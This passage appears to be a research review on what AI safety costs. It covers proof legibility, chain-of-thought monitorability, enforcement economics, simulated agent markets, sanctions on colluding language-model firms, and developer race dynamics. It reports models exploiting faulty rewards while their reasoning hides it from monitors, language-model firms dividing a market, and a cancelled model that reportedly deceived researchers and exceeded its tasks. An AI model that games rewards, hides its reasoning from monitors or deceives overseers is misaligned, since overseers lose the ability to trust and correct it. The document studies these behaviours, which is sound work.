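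Separation removes the conflict because the verifier's opinion no longer affects how the system finds answers. In the joint game, a prover can raise its score by avoiding a correct but difficult line of reasoning. The solver never trains against the verifier, and the translator loses reward if it changes the answer, so pressure to be convincing can alter only the presentation. This also limits the possible loss. If the solver is right on a share a of problems and the translator changes the answer on a share u, then

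accuracy of the pair ≥ a − u.

On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so adding it could lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3% |

The solver and the pair differ by a single problem. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it. The result shows that a model can copy an answer while rewriting the argument, but there is little evidence about whether the new argument is easier to check.

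Kim and Lee did not test legibility on people. They report the verifier's scores during training, but not how often it accepted correct proofs or rejected wrong ones on the test problems. They observe that the proofs became shorter and more structured. In their one published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before the game, the translator's proof computed 126 for the second day, added 42 and gave 168. After eight rounds, it computed 126 and gave 168 without showing the addition. The misleading translator's final proof also computed 126, but gave that as the answer. The two final proofs differ only in their last number. Training removed the step a checker most needed, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which proof is right, though one example can't represent the whole test set.

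The figure of 22.3 percent for joint training probably exaggerates the legibility tax. Kim and Lee's joint model kept about 27 percent of the accuracy gained by the solver (12.7 of 47.4 points), compared with half in the original experiment. They changed several details of the method, including the models, the learning algorithm and the verifier's training objective, and they stopped after four rounds because the misleading prover could no longer catch up. They also acknowledge that their joint model could not reason before writing its proof, and that this could be another main cause of the loss. A joint model with private working space would be a better comparison. If it matched the solver, one model could avoid the loss by writing its reasoning and its proof as separate texts, and a second model would be unnecessary.

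The models were also small. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion, about a fifth as many. This gap is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in computation in the original experiment, so the results provide little evidence about whether a very weak checker could follow a very strong solver.

The separated system also writes every solution twice, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. The extra writing may be worthwhile for a maths problem. The system is less suited to overseeing an agent's conduct, because the translator shows that an answer is right but not how the solver reached it. An overseer who wants to know whether a coding agent cheated on its tests needs the reasoning that the agent used.

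### Paying for readable reasoning with computation

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent relied on a hint or exploited a fault in its reward. OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In one type of evaluation, researchers add a hint to a question and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.

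The main score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases left alone).

A monitor that flags 80 percent of real cases and leaves 90 percent of innocent ones unflagged scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by up to a factor of about 100, and ran each model with different amounts of reasoning. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. At the same level of capability, a small model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. A likely reason is that a larger model does more internal computation for each token, so less of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

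Choosing the small model takes more computation, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses 1 unit per token and needs 15,000 tokens. The small model then uses 15,000 units instead of 10,000, a tax of 50 percent. The monitor also has fifteen times as much to read. If both models produce tokens at a similar speed, the small one takes longer to answer, and OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay.

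OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of capability. The two uses are consistent, because the large model could instead have used the extra 5,000 units for more reasoning, which would have made it slightly more capable than the small one. A developer can therefore use more computation to keep capability the same, or accept a small loss of capability instead. OpenAI plots several of these trade-offs but gives no single figure for the tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others, so the size of the tax is uncertain even for this family of models.

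OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether a hint had influenced them, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had reasoned briefly at first. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the models' replies to these questions. Developers could ask such questions only in suspicious cases instead of having models reason at greater length every time.

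Replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer works only while the smaller model can reach the same result. In 2025 the outlook for monitoring models' reasoning was favourable. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on hard problems they had solved. It graded legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer. All five models scored between 95 and 100 percent on both. OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, though it warned that larger runs might differ.

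Newer models are harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, collected developers' own reports up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that monitorability fell substantially for GPT-6 Astra, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. If a large model can do things that no smaller model can do however long it reasons, the developer can't get the same capability by giving a smaller model more computation, and has to give up capability or monitor the model less well.

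### Whether stronger models explain themselves worse

A comparison of open models somewhat supports the idea that capable models write less helpful reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) showed two weak models progressively longer portions of 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, and recorded how often the weak models reached the right answer. Their measure, transfer utility, is high when the reasoning helps early and often.

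The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of twelve in transfer utility. Across models and tasks, Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy, came first and third in transfer utility. Ranking the twelve models by their overall results gives a correlation of about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, so the comparison can't show that making any model more helpful to weak readers would have reduced its accuracy.

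The tradeoff with length is clearer. Several of the models that helped weak readers most were also among the most long-winded, although Roytburg and colleagues found that length did not entirely explain the rankings. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second in transfer utility, used an average of 5,716 tokens, while Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh, used 686.

A monitor may read every step of a model's answer and still miss which steps produced the result. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated each step's importance by running a model many times to see how much including the step changed its chance of success. They trained another model to judge importance from the text. Training improved its judgments considerably on wrong answers, but on correct ones its score stayed far from the best possible.

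### How rewards change what models write

Davies and Bearman note that penalising what a monitor flags can make reasoning less informative. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on chains of thought. Rewards that depend only on the final output also affect the reasoning, sometimes for the better.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and tracked how well a monitor could read their reasoning. The table gives changes in the monitoring score, averaged over both models and three groups of tests. The second column shows the largest gain within 300 training steps, and the third shows the further change by step 800.

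| Training tasks | Early gain | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early gain is the best result at any checkpoint, so random variation inflates it somewhat. The pattern across tasks is more informative. Training on following instructions, such as keeping to a required format, helped most early on, and adding it to the other tasks improved monitoring throughout. Xiong and colleagues also took models already trained on all the other tasks and trained them for 600 more steps on following instructions. The peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain this, since later gains without instruction training were much smaller.

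Monitorability and capability rose together on some tasks and moved in opposite directions on others. Training only on instruction-following tasks did not reliably improve general performance, while training on a mixture of tasks improved both monitorability and general performance. The trade-off between monitorability and capability therefore varied, and the choice of training data could reduce it.

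Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to lower entropy. As the models settled on a narrower range of responses, the monitor read them more successfully. Nobody was rewarding readability in these runs, so the narrowing isn't a case of oversight curbing exploration, though it resembles one. Entropy often falls as a model learns which answers earn reward, and the experiment doesn't show that a model has to explore less to become readable. Letting models write longer reasoning during training raised their performance but could reduce the gains in monitorability. This complicates OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps a monitor, although that finding was about how long a finished model reasons, not how it was trained.

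A faulty reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative even when training involves no monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on the same questions. They rewarded one model in each pair for doing the task as described and the other for something different. The three faulty rewards favoured answers above the stated word limit, a preference for text by Google's Gemini over that by Anthropic's Claude, and code that passed some tests but failed others.

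Models trained with the faulty rewards exploited them in 87 percent of outputs on average, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of those cases. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only where the text contained clues, such as a draft of the faulty program. Average monitoring scores stayed low even when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the question, so the low scores did not depend on contradictory instructions.

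The researchers can apply their remedy without knowing the fault in advance. A language model reads outputs that earned different rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward. They then restart training, showing the model the description in half of its attempts but updating it as if it had never seen the description. The model learns to mention what it is aiming for when it gets only the ordinary question.

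| Average over three models and three tasks | Ordinary training | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that exploit the reward | 87% | 79% |
| Monitor's detection rate | 18% | 85% |
| Score for spotting exploitation | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Score for spotting the faulty reward | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Under ordinary training, the monitor flagged almost nothing, so the score for spotting the faulty reward was below the 0.25 that a coin toss would get. The descriptions made the models much easier to monitor but mostly left the bad behaviour in place. Most of the drop in exploitation came from one model on the word-limit task, where the rate fell from 100 to 45 percent. That model earned less of the reward it trained on but followed the user's instructions more often.

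This transparency requires a second training run and leads to more false alarms. In the text-comparison task, the correct reward favoured equal scores because people had liked both texts equally. In the inferred description, the aim was to make the scores as close to a tie as possible, whatever the quality of the texts. Models that had learned the right behaviour repeated this aim in their reasoning, so the monitor flagged them.

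## What safety costs in simulated markets, and when the price is worth paying

In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, a false alarm only lowered the monitor's score. When a flag leads to a fine or a ban, false alarms also take reward from agents that behaved well and weaken the incentive to behave well. The economics of law enforcement explains both effects. Two simulations from 2026 extend the subject to markets of artificial agents, where safety often burdens some participants and benefits others.

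### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and money on something else. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the fine is f, the expected utility is

p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y),

where U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, this is simply Y − pf. The expected penalty, pf, then deters the offence when it exceeds the gain over the best lawful alternative. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, recalls using this rule when he was late for an oral examination. He compared the likely cost of a parking ticket with the price of a car park, and parked illegally.

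An agent trained to maximise its expected return fits the simple version, because its expected return depends on p and f only through their product. Becker shows that an authority could save money with such offenders by catching very few and fining them heavily. This approach is harder to use with a learning agent, which has to receive a penalty during training before the penalty can change its policy.

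Suppose a trading agent earns 10 a round with readable messages and 12 with opaque ones. A monitor checks some of the rounds and fines the agent 10 if the message looks opaque. It fines the agent in 60 percent of checks on opaque messages and, by mistake, in 20 percent of checks on readable ones. The agent could also leave the market and earn 8.5 elsewhere.

| Rounds checked | Readable messages earn | Opaque messages earn | Best choice |
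|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.5 | 10.5 | Opaque |
| 50% | 9.0 | 9.0 | Tie |
| 60% | 8.8 | 8.4 | Readable |
| 100% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Leave |

Without false alarms, the monitor would need to check only a third of the rounds, and an agent with readable messages would keep its full 10. With them, the monitor has to check half the rounds, and that agent loses 1. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, cover the general case. An offence with gain g pays when

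g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C) · p · f,

where p is the chance of being checked, ε_A is the chance that a check clears a guilty person and ε_C is the chance that it convicts an innocent one. In the example the bracket is 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4, so only 40 percent of the nominal penalty deters. Unlike in Liu's game, opacity pays here, so the difference in expected fines has to outweigh a gain of 2.

Once the monitor checks more than 75 percent of rounds, even agents with readable messages are better off leaving. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves a similar result for firms that audit applicants. Under its assumptions, welfare peaks at the audit rate that just deters cheating. Further audits only flag more honest applicants by mistake, until qualified people stop applying. Raising the penalty instead of the audit rate does not solve this problem, because it concentrates the same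 expected loss on fewer honest applicants. If the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty, as the paper assumes, rare and very heavy fines are a poor choice.

Some mistakes don't weaken deterrence. Lando's *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* distinguishes misjudging an act from blaming the wrong person. If a monitor fines one agent for another's message, the innocent agent loses money, but it would run the same risk whether or not it also sent opaque messages, so its incentive to avoid them hardly changes.

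The cost of being readable matters too. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an AI agent can submit a misleading report to get a forbidden action approved. It gains V if it succeeds and loses L if an audit exposes it. The published condition has the costs of the two kinds of report the wrong way round. Working from the paper's own payoffs, a detection probability p deters misreporting when

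p · (V + L) ≥ V + (cost of an honest report − cost of a misleading one).

With V = 4 and L = 6, the auditor has to catch 40 percent of misleading reports if they cost the same to produce as honest ones, and 50 percent if honest ones cost 1 more. A legibility tax therefore raises the enforcement needed to make agents legible.

### SWARM's taxes, audits and freezes

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the cost of several kinds of enforcement in SWARM, a simulated market. Honest agents make good progress on their tasks, opportunistic ones cut corners, deceptive ones look productive without producing anything, and adversarial ones try to do harm. One agent proposes an interaction to another, and software scores the interaction on task progress, rework, rejected work and the partner's engagement. It converts the score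 v, from −1 to 1, into a probability that the interaction was beneficial:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)).

In the baseline market, the two agents share a surplus of 2p − (1 − p), while outsiders suffer an expected harm of 2(1 − p). Welfare is the agents' total payoff, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless a rule makes the agents pay for it. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions.

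Toxicity can't fall below 0.12 on this scale, because the score never exceeds 1 and so p never exceeds 0.88. Aiersilan and Savitt put the average p of honest agents at 0.742, so even an entirely honest market would have a toxicity of about 0.26. Toxicity is also an average per interaction, so a rule that halves the amount of trade can halve the total harm and leave toxicity unchanged.

The table shows what happened when they changed one rule at a time in a market of seven agents, with five runs per setting.

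| Change | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on interactions, from 0 to 10% | 136 → 109 | 0.294 → 0.300 |
| Tax on interactions, from 0 to 30% | 136 → 72 | 0.294 → 0.313 |
| Share of interactions audited, from 0 to 50% | 112 → 107 | 0.299 → 0.300 |
| Freeze threshold, from 0.65 to 0.35 | 147 → 109 | 0.327 → 0.300 |
| Freeze threshold, from 0.35 to 0.20 | 109 → 38 | 0.300 → 0.335 |

The tax could not have deterred harm even among agents that respond to incentives, because it applies equally to good and bad interactions. Aiersilan and Savitt call it a pure deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody. That is true in the simulation, where nobody receives the money, but a real government could spend the revenue, and only the trade that the tax prevented would be lost.

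Freezing is more selective, since the software suspends only agents whose recent toxicity passes a threshold. Tightening the threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 cut welfare by 26 percent and toxicity by 8 percent. The drop in toxicity is larger than it looks, because it closed about two fifths of the gap to an entirely honest market. Tightening the threshold further to 0.20 made both welfare and toxicity worse, probably because the average honest agent, at 0.26, is over this limit. The market then loses good interactions along with bad ones, much as Liu's strictest setting punished readable and unreadable agents alike.

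Aiersilan and Savitt's headline result is less informative than these sweeps. They report that strict governance lowered welfare by 40 percent, from 181 to 109, with toxicity at 0.300 in both cases. But the two markets had different agents and different payoffs:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
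| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Surplus from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to outsiders | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The governed market included an extra opportunist and an agent that tries to cause harm, yet it was no more toxic than the baseline. The strict rules may therefore have prevented a rise in toxicity, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the 40 percent the rules caused.

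The agents also follow scripts, so honest agents stay honest and deceptive ones stay deceptive, however often the software audits or fines them. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the agents record penalties in their accounts but don't adapt to them. Becker's condition therefore can't influence the agents' behaviour, and the flat response to audits isn't evidence that audits fail to deter. Freezes can lower toxicity without changing behaviour because they remove bad agents from the market.

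One kind of agent, the "threshold dancer", does respond to a rule, because it is scripted to try to stay just inside the limit for a freeze. A market with three of them had the highest welfare of all, at 355, but its toxicity was 0.353 and it failed the safety criteria in every run. Its freeze limit was also the loosest, at 0.80, so this result doesn't show how well such agents would do under a tighter one.

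### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Another rule in SWARM makes each agent pay a share ρ of the expected harm to outsiders. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowered welfare from 262 to −67.5, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that full liability makes the market unsustainable. Based on their payoff formulas, a simpler explanation seems to be that full liability charged the agents twice for the same harm.

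At a toxicity of 0.315, the average interaction creates a surplus of 2 × 0.685 − 0.315 = 1.055 and harm of 2 × 0.315 = 0.63. The formulas charge each agent ρ times the whole harm, so at ρ = 1 the two agents pay a total of 1.26. Since welfare fell by about 330, there must have been about 262 interactions, each worth 1.00 to the agents before liability, which is close to the expected 1.055. If the agents had split a single charge, there would have been 523 interactions worth only 0.50 each.

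| Share ρ paid by each agent | Reported welfare | Surplus minus harm, counted once | Lowest p at which an interaction pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262 | 97 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 97 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −67.5 | 97 | 0.71 |

The agents behaved the same way at every setting, so the market's value to society, with harm included, stayed at about 97. The welfare figure leaves out the harm when there is no liability and includes it twice under full liability.

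The last column, which ignores taxes and reputation, shows what liability could do if agents could refuse bad deals. An interaction benefits society when its surplus exceeds its harm, which requires p to be at least 0.60. Agents that pay nothing would accept anything above 0.33, including many interactions that do more harm than good. Agents that each pay half the harm would refuse exactly those harmful interactions. At ρ = 1 they would also refuse worthwhile interactions between 0.60 and 0.71. Polinsky and Shavell give the same rule for fines, which should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people go ahead only if they gain more than others lose.

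In a further experiment with full liability, an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions cut toxicity by 34 percent and raised welfare by 137 percent compared with a fixed threshold. Aiersilan and Savitt also report that welfare recovered when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. They don't give the starting values, and a percentage gain is hard to interpret if welfare started below zero. But the direction of the changes fits the table, since liability can improve a market when someone can respond to it.

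Agents that are free to refuse proposals can refuse too many. When Aiersilan and Savitt put GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI language model, in a market with deceptive traders, it rejected about 73 of 80 proposals.

### Fining language models that divide a market

Language models do respond to incentives. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), they run two competing firms. Each firm makes products A and B and decides every round how many units of each to sell. If the two firms together sell Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2 dollars. The first firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in its cheaper product.

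The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either with the same model on both sides or with two different ones. Each of three regimes had 90 runs:

- Firms in the first group had no rules against collusion.
- In the second group, every prompt contained a written ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that somebody might be monitoring.
- In the third group, a program checked the public market data and applied published sanctions. It started with a warning, then took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend a firm. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit against later fines. Each round, the program told both firms where they stood and how to recover.

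*Institutional AI* states a version of Becker's condition, under which a sanction deters collusion if its probability times its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. In this market, a firm earns about $1,444 a round if both firms compete and $1,800 if they divide the market perfectly, a gain of $356. A 35 percent fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters collusion if the program imposes it in more than 56 percent of colluding rounds. A 100 percent fine needs to be imposed in only 20 percent. Detection can therefore be less reliable for repeat offenders, who face higher fines.

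Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run by how far the firms specialised, and how concentrated each product's sales were, compared with normal competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Public sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

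Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 5 under sanctions. Under the written ban it occurred in 40 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.46), and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions lowered the average grade for all three models and all three mixed pairs.

The sanctions may not explain the whole effect, because the sanctioned firms also got regular feedback and specific advice, while the written ban was the same every round. The notices told firms to diversify across products, which directly improves their grade. A group that received the notices without the fines would show how much the fines mattered. The program also punished the same patterns that the grades measure, so firms could have learned to split both products evenly while keeping output low and prices high.

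The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some early collusion, but they don't report how often it punished firms that were competing normally. About 43 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, and the program must have acted in at least 34 of these. It may have corrected those firms early or fined some of them by mistake.

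### Lower profits and better prices

Total profit was 16 percent lower under sanctions than with no rules. For a robot team, that loss would be a safety premium, but colluding firms earn part of their profit at their customers' expense. The market's equations give the results of three kinds of behaviour. Buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

| Each firm sells per round | Price | Profit, both firms | Buyers' gain | Total |
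|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 of its cheaper product, 26.7 of the other (competition) | $63.33 | $2,889 | $2,689 | $5,578 |
| 60 and 0 (perfect division) | $70.00 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $2,875 | $3,613 | $6,488 |

Moving from perfect division to competition costs the firms $711 a round and gains buyers $889. Buyers gain more than the firms lose because some people who could not afford the higher price now buy. Measured by profit alone, this is a 20 percent premium, although society is $178 better off.

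The third row shows how the grades can mislead. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that firms often settled near 80 and 5 in a 2024 experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, which they set out to replicate. They would grade this as severe collusion because the firms specialise so heavily. Yet the price is lower and buyers gain more than under competition. Each firm makes mostly what it can make cheaply, and both sell more than would maximise their profits. Forcing these firms to diversify could leave buyers worse off.

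The published profits don't settle which of these cases applies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report an "excess" profit of 26.63 without rules, but they compare the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round ($79,829 / $2,889 = 27.63, less 1). One of their published notices comes from round 25, so the runs had at least 25 rounds, and the unregulated firms together earned at most $3,193 a round. If the runs had 28 rounds or more, these firms earned less than they would have under competition. The results show that sanctions broke up the division of the market, but they don't include output or prices, so they don't show that buyers benefited.

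Some of the lost profit also went to fines. If each of the 427 fines took a firm's full competitive profit for one round, they would total about $6,900 per run, roughly half of the $13,014 drop. Becker treats fines as transfers with a social cost of about zero, because someone else receives the money. The fines are therefore a premium for the firms but not for society, apart from the cost of running the monitor.

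### Who pays and who benefits

A safety measure is worth its price to society when

harm avoided − premium > 0.

The freeze thresholds in SWARM allow a rough estimate of total harm. In that market, a beneficial interaction creates a surplus of 2.5, while a harmful one loses 1.5 and does 3 in harm to outsiders. Dividing reported welfare by the average surplus gives the approximate number of interactions, and from that the total harm. This ignores taxes and reputation bonuses.

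| Freeze threshold | Agents' welfare | Estimated harm to outsiders | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 147 | 121 | 26 |
| 0.35 | 109 | 75 | 34 |
| 0.20 | 38 | 33 | 5 |

Tightening the threshold to 0.35 lowers the agents' welfare by about 38 and reduces harm to outsiders by about 46. The net gain of about 7 is so small that the ignored terms could reverse it. Tightening further to 0.20 reduces harm by another 42 but lowers welfare by 70, so it isn't worth doing. The loosest rule would be best if only welfare counted, and the strictest if only total harm did.

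The agents would vote against even the worthwhile change, because they pay the 38 and get none of the 46. AI developers are in a similar position when they pay for safety measures that mostly protect other people. If a developer captures a share k of the benefit, it gains from a measure only when k times the harm avoided exceeds the premium. With the figures above, k would have to be at least 84 percent.

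### Why competition discourages paying

Rivalry between developers adds to the problem, because a safer developer may also lose its place in the market. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a simple model from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe each round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and has a cost, while Unsafe moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front wins a prize, or the two share it if they tie, and a company that suffers a setback loses everything it earned.

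Suppose the prize is 100, Safe costs 1 a round, the race lasts nine rounds, and a company that always chooses Unsafe has a 40 percent chance of a setback. Leaving aside other income, a company can expect:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 41 | −9 |
| Always unsafe | 60 | 30 |

A company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe companies each get 30, while two safe ones would each get 41. An expected fine of just over 19 would keep a company safe if its rival is safe. If the rival is unsafe, the fine has to exceed 39, so enforcement that covers only some developers needs to be much harsher. A chance of setback above 59 percent would also deter a company from being unsafe, as long as its rival stays safe.

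People's behaviour broadly fits the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on their opponent's last move.

In this game, a company's recklessness endangers only itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds a disaster that would harm everyone, and divides the incentive to race into impatience, the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for first place. Only the contest disappears when a developer has no rivals. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. Transparency between developers can therefore lower the premium, because a company that can see its rival holding back has less reason to rush.

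OpenAI accepted such a safety premium in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers did not get what Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement at working without human help, though OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

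The cancellation shows that a developer in a race will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but OpenAI had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more the week before. A company with nothing new to sell would have lost more by waiting, and the race experiment suggests that it would have been more tempted to go ahead.

OpenAI had also allowed for competitive pressure in its written safety policy. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under a clause like this, one developer's refusal to adopt safeguards can lead its rivals to weaken their own.
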